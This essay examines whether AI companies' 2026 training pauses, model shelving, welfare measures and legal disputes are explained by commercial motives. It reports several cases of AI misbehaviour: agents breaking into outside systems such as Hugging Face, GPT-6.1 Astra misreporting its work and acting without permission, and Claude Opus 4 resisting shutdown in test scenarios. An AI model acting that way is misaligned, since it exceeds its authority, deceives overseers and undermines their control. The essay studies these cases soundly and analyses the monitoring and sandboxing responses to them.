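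Anthropic's pause was narrower. The news site OODA Loop reports that the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and closed its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of these environments were still closed at the end of August, pending manual review or better monitoring. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems where models run code.

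OpenAI's September pause covered the most work but lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, had not verified its repairs. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it will continue to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

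### What a week's delay might cost

OpenAI writes that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but neither it nor Anthropic has published a figure. Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying a new model by a week costs far less than that, because customers keep paying for existing models.

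If the new model would have raised revenue by 5 per cent, an invented figure, each week's delay would cost about $65 million. A much higher estimate comes from assuming that a week's delay puts the whole company a week behind. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, or about 2.9 per cent a week. At the same rate, revenue in the next quarter would be $24.4 billion, or about $23.7 billion if everything happened a week later, so the delay would cost nearly $700 million in that quarter. This is probably too high, because growth does not depend entirely on launching models on time.

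Neither estimate includes the cost of the chips. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. A company that pauses training still pays for its chips. If it can use them to serve customers instead of leaving them idle, the pause costs much less and might raise revenue for a while. OpenAI used at least some of its computing power to run AI agents that searched its own systems for weaknesses, which earned it nothing directly.

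Some costs continue after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic reports about 1 per cent for its newer misuse classifiers, though these do a different job. Few customers would choose a model because its developer had monitored the training, so OpenAI's expense is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the commercial account.

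### Scarce chips and Claude Mythos Preview

According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said in early April that it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Instead, it sold Mythos Preview to selected organisations at more than twice what it later charged for Mythos 5. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with broad classifiers.

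A shortage of chips could explain part of this. It limited sales of Fable in June, and Anthropic probably could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos in April either. The company may have earned nearly as much from a small group that paid a high price as it would have from a wider release.

But scarcity explains the high price better than it explains the restriction. A company that cared only about revenue would have sold its limited capacity to the highest bidders, whereas Anthropic chose which organisations could buy the model and gave priority to cyber defenders. Fear of liability is a better commercial explanation, since a serious attack by someone who had bought Mythos openly could have been very expensive for the company. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its power. Because the restriction cost Anthropic little and had two plausible indirect commercial benefits,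 the case is only weak evidence against the broad version of the account.

### Liability and the pauses after the break-ins

The summer's incidents gave both companies urgent, self-interested reasons to pause training. The owners of the affected systems might sue, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, and any company would shut down a process that damaged its equipment. Most training resumed once the companies had strengthened their defences, as one would expect if they mainly feared another breach.

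Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's pause of its largest training run. The company kept the run stopped partly to gather evidence, through smaller experiments, that its models were aligned. If it had cared only about liability, it could have restarted once it had sealed off the training systems. Still, even a company concerned only with liability would have wanted this evidence if it doubted that it could contain a more capable model.

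The delay may have improved the product too. OpenAI strengthened its alignment training over the summer, and reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break into off-limits systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. A business would pay more for an agent that respects restrictions. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks target software that other systems rely on. The two tests set different tasks, so both results may be right, but the institute's independent finding makes it less certain that customers got a more obedient model.

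### GPT-6.1 Astra as a faulty product

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was days or weeks from launch and better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing long tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. But it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with work without asking the user's permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

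Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that making a model less likely to stop at obstacles can also make it more likely to continue when it should ask first. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

These faults would matter to paying customers. OpenAI meant the model for ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, where it might change a company's files and then misreport what it had done. A developer that cared about safety only for the sake of sales could have withheld the model over the same faults, since keeping a bad product off the market protects revenue. This case is therefore consistent with the strict version of the commercial account.

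OpenAI also had good substitutes on sale. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the announcement (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). By mid-November at the latest, it was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists November prices per million input and output tokens of $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra's price had fallen by 20 per cent since GPT-6 and that Sol's had not changed since GPT-6.1. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have cost $10 and $50, five times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol.

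In the November versions, Sol scored less than 0.5 per cent below Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. If the two GPT-6.1 models were similarly close, many programmers would have lost little when OpenAI withheld the more expensive one, though customers with harder projects would have lost more.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November. The original launch was planned for October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra. OpenAI lost the extra revenue the upgrade would have brought in during the delay, and the chance to show the model at its developer conference, which opened the day after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the replacement arrived just before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation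 of $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning and corrected it later, as software companies often do. By announcing its decision to shelve the model, it also told customers and competitors that its newest model had got worse at following instructions. The decision is reasonable evidence that safety staff could stop a launch at OpenAI in 2026, but it doesn't show whether their objections would have prevailed if customers had liked the model.

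### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's most recent delay is harder to explain commercially. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next large model from November until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries CNN's report, says Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

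Anthropic said it would use the pause to strengthen its defences. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, monitoring and similar work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was moving sensitive models to isolated computers. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

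If the training delay postponed the launch by the same six weeks, it would cost about $390 million on the lower estimate above. The loss would come later, when the model would otherwise have gone on sale. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all.

The model did not exist yet, so Anthropic had no faulty product to withhold. Liability is a weaker explanation than in August, because the company was not responding to a new breach. Scarce chips remain a possible explanation, since delaying a run frees capacity for customers. If the isolated computers were not ready, Anthropic might have had to wait anyway. Better security also protects the company's most valuable asset from theft.

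Competition should have made the delay less attractive, since a company interested only in profit would normally want its next model sooner under such pressure. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra then beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 per cent on Agents' Last Exam at about one twentieth of the cost.

Investors nevertheless seem to have welcomed the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have thought that caution reduced the risk of an expensive accident or a government ban. The rise was a payoff, but it came after the decision and doesn't show that Anthropic expected it. The company had listed its shares only 11 days earlier and had little experience of how shareholders would react. Nolan also reports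 mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once among Anthropic's closest allies, which gave the company another reason to want a visible act of restraint.

Of these cases, the delay is the best evidence against the broad version of the commercial account, but it had barely begun by early December. Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with security in January. An extension would be stronger evidence, because the company would know more about the cost by then.

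### Weaker promises to pause

Before any of this happened, both companies had given themselves more freedom not to pause. Anthropic's safety framework once committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the world might become less safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic need not pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

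OpenAI had added a related clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

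Such clauses let the least careful developer influence the others. Suppose three companies each score 10 on a scale of safeguards, and one then drops to 4 and releases a dangerous model. If the other two had a clause like OpenAI's but without its check on overall risk, each could drop to 5 and still be more careful than the first. That check is the important part, but OpenAI would carry it out itself.

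Commerce explains well why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when it did. Such a promise has almost no effect on a company's business while its models are weak, but becomes a heavy burden as they approach the level at which it would have to pause. Anthropic withdrew the promise about two months before it judged Mythos too dangerous for public release. Its argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to keep up with its competitors would also have had reason to make it.

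The pauses that followed show that a company can drop its obligation to pause and still pause training. Anthropic paused some training within months, even though its policy no longer bound it in the same way. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and the completed ones lasted only weeks. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of how either company would behave if safety required a pause long enough to lose the lead.

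OpenAI has moved towards stricter promises since the summer. It began rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company's new requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI has not yet operated under these requirements while a rival was clearly ahead.

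### Why Amodei wants companies to slow together

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed evaluators inside the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its October prospectus, the company did not intend to take the other steps unless the whole industry did.

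In his November essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic's CEO calls a full pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

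The argument for coordination is that a company that slows down alone achieves little. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its pledge, and Gan's racing model supports it. In August Anthropic had asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing together. Companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and they cannot see whether a rival has stopped a training run. By November Amodei had concluded that only legislation could make everyone comply.

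A profit-seeking developer could support this proposal too. A shared limit hurts each company less than slowing down alone, and it spares the leaders an expensive race while making it harder for newcomers to overtake them. The call for coordination is therefore weaker evidence of a noncommercial motive than the delay Anthropic imposed on itself. If that delay was meant to encourage cooperation, the first response was limited. Within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, which would restrain future systems without delaying OpenAI's next one.

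## Welfare measures for AI models

Model welfare means the possible interests of an AI system, and the measures a company takes in case it has any. Most of the measures Anthropic has taken cost very little, whereas a training pause can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Welfare measures look like ideal counterexamples to the view that commerce explains what developers adopt, because the supposed beneficiary is the product and cannot pay for anything.

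### What Anthropic does for its models

In September 2024 Anthropic hired Kyle Fish, its first full-time employee working on AI welfare, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. In April 2025 it announced in *Exploring model welfare* a research programme on how to tell whether a model's welfare deserves moral consideration, how much its preferences and signs of distress matter, and which practical, low-cost measures might help. Anthropic acknowledged that scientists do not agree on whether AI systems could be conscious or on how to study the question.

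The first change users could notice came on 15 August 2025, when Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the tests behind the decision, in which Opus 4 showed a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and a pattern of "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. Claude may end a conversation only after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or if the user asks. It is not supposed to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

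In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company that keeps them can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and to record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. Its answers included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic produced a first version of each.

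Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model in the Claude app, and others can apply for API access. When the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, Anthropic suggested a blog. Staff would review its weekly essays for at least three months but not edit them. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

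The latest measure is a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Anthropic's models, in force from 12 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that it exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes, testing and research. *Cos'è il "benessere dei modelli" e perché Anthropic vieta di maltrattare Claude* (Flora, 2026) notes that the ban also covers businesses that build Claude into their own software. Enforcement still relies mainly on Claude's ability to end a conversation. Anthropic can suspend an account for any breach of its policy, but has not made clear whether it would do so for abuse of its models.

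Outsiders can check the measures that users see, but they cannot confirm that the weights are in storage, and they know about the interviews only from Anthropic.

Other developers have done much less in public. Google DeepMind advertised in April 2025 for a scientist to study subjects including machine consciousness, according to Observer's *Anthropic Is Hiring Researchers to Study A.I. Consciousness and Welfare* (2025). But thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, considers Anthropic the only lab that takes the problem seriously enough to try to address it.

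### A small cost against a possible wrong

Anthropic does not claim that Claude is conscious. It argues that a cheap precaution is worth taking if it might prevent a serious wrong. In symbols, a measure is worthwhile if

*C* < *pqH*

where *C* is its cost, *p* is the probability that the model has interests that matter morally, *q* is the probability that the measure serves those interests, and *H* is how bad it would be to neglect them, expressed in money. Suppose that storing a model's weights costs $1,800 a year, *p* is 1 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent. Storage is then worthwhile if neglecting the model's interests for a year would be at least as bad as losing $1.8 million.

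Fish has estimated a 20 per cent chance that there is "at least a glimmer of conscious or sentient experience" somewhere in the process. This is not an estimate of *p*, because a model might have a glimmer of experience without any interest in, for example, the survival of its weights. The argument is strongest for storing weights, because deletion is irreversible and a company that keeps them can wait for better evidence.

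The value of *q* is especially uncertain. Nobody knows what would be good for a language model, if anything would, and Anthropic relies partly on asking the model. The company concedes that the context and the model's level of trust in Anthropic can bias the answers. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. The essay also includes the case for asking from Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that works with Anthropic on such interviews. Long thinks models' answers could become more meaningful as models improve, and that asking now sets a good precedent.

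Training can make a model's answers to welfare questions less informative. thezvi thinks Claude Opus 4.7 answered them as if it had learned how in training. Claude Opus 5, a later model, had the best welfare results of any recent model, but in *Claude Opus 5* thezvi suspects it was mainly the best at taking the tests. If a developer trains a model to sound content, nobody can use how content it sounds to judge whether the welfare measures work.

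### What the measures cost

Anthropic has not published the cost of its welfare work, but the known parts are small. In September 2025 it had one welfare researcher and was advertising for another at $315,000 to $340,000 a year. Two researchers paid at the top of that range would cost $680,000 a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or about $680,000 every 11 minutes.

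Storing a model's weights is even cheaper. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. At an assumed $25 per terabyte a month, three copies would cost $1,800 a year.

Keeping a model available costs much more. To get prompt answers from it, a developer has to keep it loaded on chips even when almost nobody is using it, and engineers have to keep its software working as the systems around it change. If a rarely used model needed 16 chips at $3 an hour each and half the time of an engineer who earns $400,000, keeping it available would cost about $620,000 a year.

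| Measure | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Storing 30 retired models | $54,000 |
| Two welfare researchers, salaries only | $680,000 |
| Keeping 30 retired models available to a few users | $18.6 million |

On these invented figures, keeping models available costs over 300 times as much as storing them. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number. But even $18.6 million is less than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue at the early 2026 rate. The cost would grow if many people used the old models, but so would the income from them. A shortage of chips and engineers, which can earn more on new models, probably explains the retirements better than the cost does.

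Letting a model end conversations may even save money, because a conversation uses no more computing power once it ends. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice the feature.

The measures are so cheap that they are weak evidence against the commercial account, even if Anthropic's concern is sincere. A company that valued a model's possible interests at $10,000 a year and one that valued them at $10 billion would both pay $1,800 to store its weights. A company with no concern for the model might pay it to please a few employees. The answer to the first of the four questions to ask of a costly measure, whether the cost was large, is therefore no.

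Anthropic also chooses measures partly because they are cheap. It calls preservation a "small and low-cost first step", and Fish has said that most of its welfare measures will, for now, remain low-cost and interfere with users as little as possible. Nobody can tell from such measures what the company would do if a model's apparent interests conflicted with revenue, for example if Claude showed signs of distress at work that customers pay for. Giving up that work would be much better evidence of a motive beyond commerce.

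### Users who wanted old models back

Many users have asked for retired models back, so there is some customer demand for these measures. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), protests led Sam Altman to restore it for paying subscribers within five days. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, a petition to keep it had more than 20,000 signatures.

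Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o was first withdrawn. More than 33 per cent described it as more than a tool, and 22 per cent discussed it as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*, which summarises a report in Wired. People who post about losing a model are probably more attached to it than most users. Some Chinese users threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors.

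The campaign to save GPT-4o was still running eight months after the model's retirement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that one supporter proposed in October that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, so that the company would not have to keep serving the model itself. In November, users also objected to the retirement of GPT-5.6 (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

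Anthropic made its commitments on retired models three months after the first GPT-4o protests, so it could foresee that some customers would welcome them. It gave the harm to users attached to particular models as one of its reasons, and it chose to keep Opus 3 available partly because many users loved it. Paying subscribers get access to Opus 3, so this measure has a direct commercial payoff, whatever else motivated it.

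Stored weights are of no use to a customer who wants to talk to the model, and retirement interviews do little for customers either. Users mostly wanted continued access, which is the expensive part, and Anthropic has extended it to only one model under these commitments.

OpenAI's decision shows the limits of such demand. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Clubic calculates as 800,000 people. OpenAI was also facing several wrongful-death lawsuits, some involving people who had discussed suicide with GPT-4o at length. Keeping a model that inspires strong attachment can therefore harm users and expose a company to liability, so both commerce and safety may favour retiring it.

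### Safer behaviour and other returns

Safer behaviour may be the most valuable indirect benefit. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it sometimes misbehaved to avoid being shut down when it had no other options. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if it handles retirement in ways they find less concerning. This is the first of its four reasons for the commitments, and the last is model welfare, which it calls the most speculative.

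If models misbehave less when told that their weights will be preserved, as hoped, then preserving weights is partly an alignment technique, and customers would benefit from more dependable models. Anthropic's announcement reports no test of this. A fairly simple test would run a model through the same scenarios with and without telling it that its weights will be preserved, and compare how often it misbehaves.

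Publicity is a less certain benefit, because the measures attract ridicule as well as praise. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) reports that after the cruelty ban, the journalist Kat Tenbarge complained that technology companies would moderate violence against AI before violence against women and minorities. The measures may also help recruitment. thezvi argues in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* that Anthropic could win a lot of goodwill by taking further easy steps on retired models. A company that adopted welfare measures mainly for goodwill would presumably have taken those steps already.

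A more cynical theory is that talk of machine consciousness protects established companies from competition. ZeroHedge's *Anthropic Bans “Sustained And Needless” Cruelty Toward Claude In New Usage Policy* (2026) summarises an essay by Peter Earle, who expects concern for AI systems to bring licences, audits and limits on testing that would keep newcomers out. The article acknowledges that nothing in the news reports connects the ban to such a strategy. Anthropic would also have much to lose from such concern, since its income depends on using Claude as a product. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company's prospectus lists as a business risk the restrictions that might follow if people came to accept AI sentience.

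### Too little or too much

Some people who take model welfare seriously think Anthropic does too little. In a forum discussion of the conversation-ending feature, one commenter doubted that it was a serious attempt to protect current models, because users can easily bypass it with functions they already know. The commenter saw it as an experiment, which is also what Anthropic calls it. If abusive conversations do distress Claude, a user can cause the same distress again by editing one message and continuing.

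The most prominent critic, Microsoft AI head Suleyman (2026), argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that developers should not build or treat AI as though it were conscious. His first objection is that the reasoning is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document setting out its intended values, which describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. When Claude then expresses uncertainty about its own status, it is repeating its training. This is a strong objection to using the model's statements as evidence for or against its having interests, but it does not show that the model has none.

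Suleyman also thinks consciousness very probably depends on biology, because language models lack a living body's drive to survive and keep itself stable, though he accepts the science is not settled. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the architecture of current networks. They add that even a conscious AI would lack the kind of consciousness that personhood requires, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. But they argue mainly against personhood, and Anthropic can store weights or let Claude end a conversation without granting it legal rights.

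Suleyman worries most about control. He points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed people were violating their rights. *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a later post in which he wrote that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for all AI development to stop until developers could design it out. Such a halt would cost the industry far more than anything Anthropic has done for its models.

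Suleyman has a commercial interest in the dispute, though his arguments still need an answer. Microsoft competes with Anthropic and is one of its biggest customers, and he has said he wants to reduce and eventually eliminate what Microsoft pays Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026).

His point about control adds a term to the cost of a welfare measure, which is then worthwhile only if

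*C* + *rD* < *pqH*

where *r* is the increase in the probability of losing control of an AI system and *D* is the damage that would result. If *D* is $1 trillion, an increase of one in a million adds $1 million to the expected cost of a measure whose storage bill is $1,800. But if Anthropic is right that gentler retirement makes models safer, *r* is negative, and the measure could be worthwhile even if Claude has no interests at all. The risk Suleyman describes comes mostly from what Anthropic teaches Claude about itself, and a developer could store weights without teaching its models anything of the kind.

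## How safety measures respond to laws and political pressure

A new law is a natural experiment in why companies adopt safety measures, because the companies do not choose its date. If a measure appears just before a rule takes effect, the rule probably explains it. If the measure is years older, the company had some other reason, though that reason may have been to prevent a law it expected, as economists' models of self-regulation predict. Anyone can check the dates, and a lawsuit has made some of Anthropic's private dealings with officials public, but the companies remain the main source on their own motives.

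### Rules that copied company practice

Since 2023 governments have mostly asked frontier developers for things that at least one of them already did.

| In effect | Rule or promise | Main requirements | Earlier company practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments (voluntary) | Test models before release, partly with outsiders, and protect their weights | Outside testing of GPT-4 |
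| May 2024 | Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks of 2023 |
| August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | EU code of practice (a voluntary way to meet binding duties) | Keep a safety framework, send regulators a report on each model, report serious incidents | Safety frameworks and system cards |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Safety frameworks and system cards |
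| September 2026 | White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with 72 hours to report an incident | Safety frameworks and system cards |

Illinois legislators took up the same subject in SB 315.

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, months before the Seoul summit called for such frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the summit's February 2025 deadline. The deadline explains the late frameworks well but cannot explain the first two, although Anthropic and OpenAI had just made promises to the White House and could see that legislators were interested.

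In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits. If developers had written their frameworks only to prevent such a law, they could then have let them lapse. None of the three did, and more companies published frameworks over the following months. The veto had eased the pressure on developers, but some remained because the Seoul deadline was still ahead.

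In Anthropic's case, SB 53 added a compliance document to a safety practice that was already more than two years old. The company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, weeks before the law took effect. It describes this document as its way of complying with SB 53 and other regulations, and its older safety framework as a voluntary policy that may go further.

Two months later, Anthropic revised the voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause training. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them decide most of what those frameworks promise, so a cautious lawyer would leave ambitious promises out. Nothing on record shows that Anthropic separated the two documents for this reason, but it weakened a voluntary promise while continuing to publish what the law required.

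A violation of California's SB 53 costs a developer at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at that quarter's rate of revenue. A company concerned only with money would hardly spend $60 million on a safeguard to avoid California's fine, but it might well do so to avoid the EU's.

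EU enforcement began in August 2026, at the same time as the training pauses and security work that followed the summer's break-ins, so nobody can separate the effect of the new fines from the effect of the incidents. Without that overlap, the start of enforcement would probably have been the best test of whether fines change behaviour.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord 17 days after promising to admit outside evaluators. The accord could have prompted those promises only if the companies already knew it was coming, though it may have made the promises harder to abandon.

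### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Political pressure can also push a developer to remove safeguards. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts of the best-documented case. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

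These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the limits technically. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions, arguing that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

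On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, and bar it from working with the department, its contractors or any other agency. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

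Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the ban. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had reason to forecast large losses because it was seeking the court's protection. A preliminary injunction on 26 March limited the damage, so nobody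 found out how accurate the forecasts were.

In the economists' decision rule, *G* is the expected cost of the regulation that a safety measure avoids. It was negative here because keeping the measure made government action more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a safety measure loses a developer a $100 million contract and adds a 20 per cent chance of a ban that would cost $3 billion. The measure then has an expected cost of $700 million, and the company would need a gain at least that large elsewhere to justify it.

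Anthropic knew of the threat when it refused. Fear of liability might explain why it would not let Claude control weapons, since a fatal error could ruin its reputation. It explains the surveillance limit less well. Refusing may have benefited the company indirectly by helping it keep its staff and the goodwill of other customers. The company may also have thought that Hegseth was bluffing or that the courts would stop him. Its earlier concessions show that it wanted the business, and it kept negotiating with the Pentagon after the ban. On 4 March a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

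The refusal is still strong evidence against the broad version of the commercial explanation. Anthropic accepted a large, specific risk to its revenue for two restrictions that few paying customers had asked for, and a competitor took the work.

### Two courts, two explanations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The judge found no evidence that the company could sabotage Claude once the department had installed it, and noted that officials had kept working with Anthropic on Mythos.

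On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in the other case. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for the president and the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first statute concerns an "adversary", while the second covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The majority therefore did not require evidence of bad intent. The dissenting judge thought the second statute, like the first, required such evidence.

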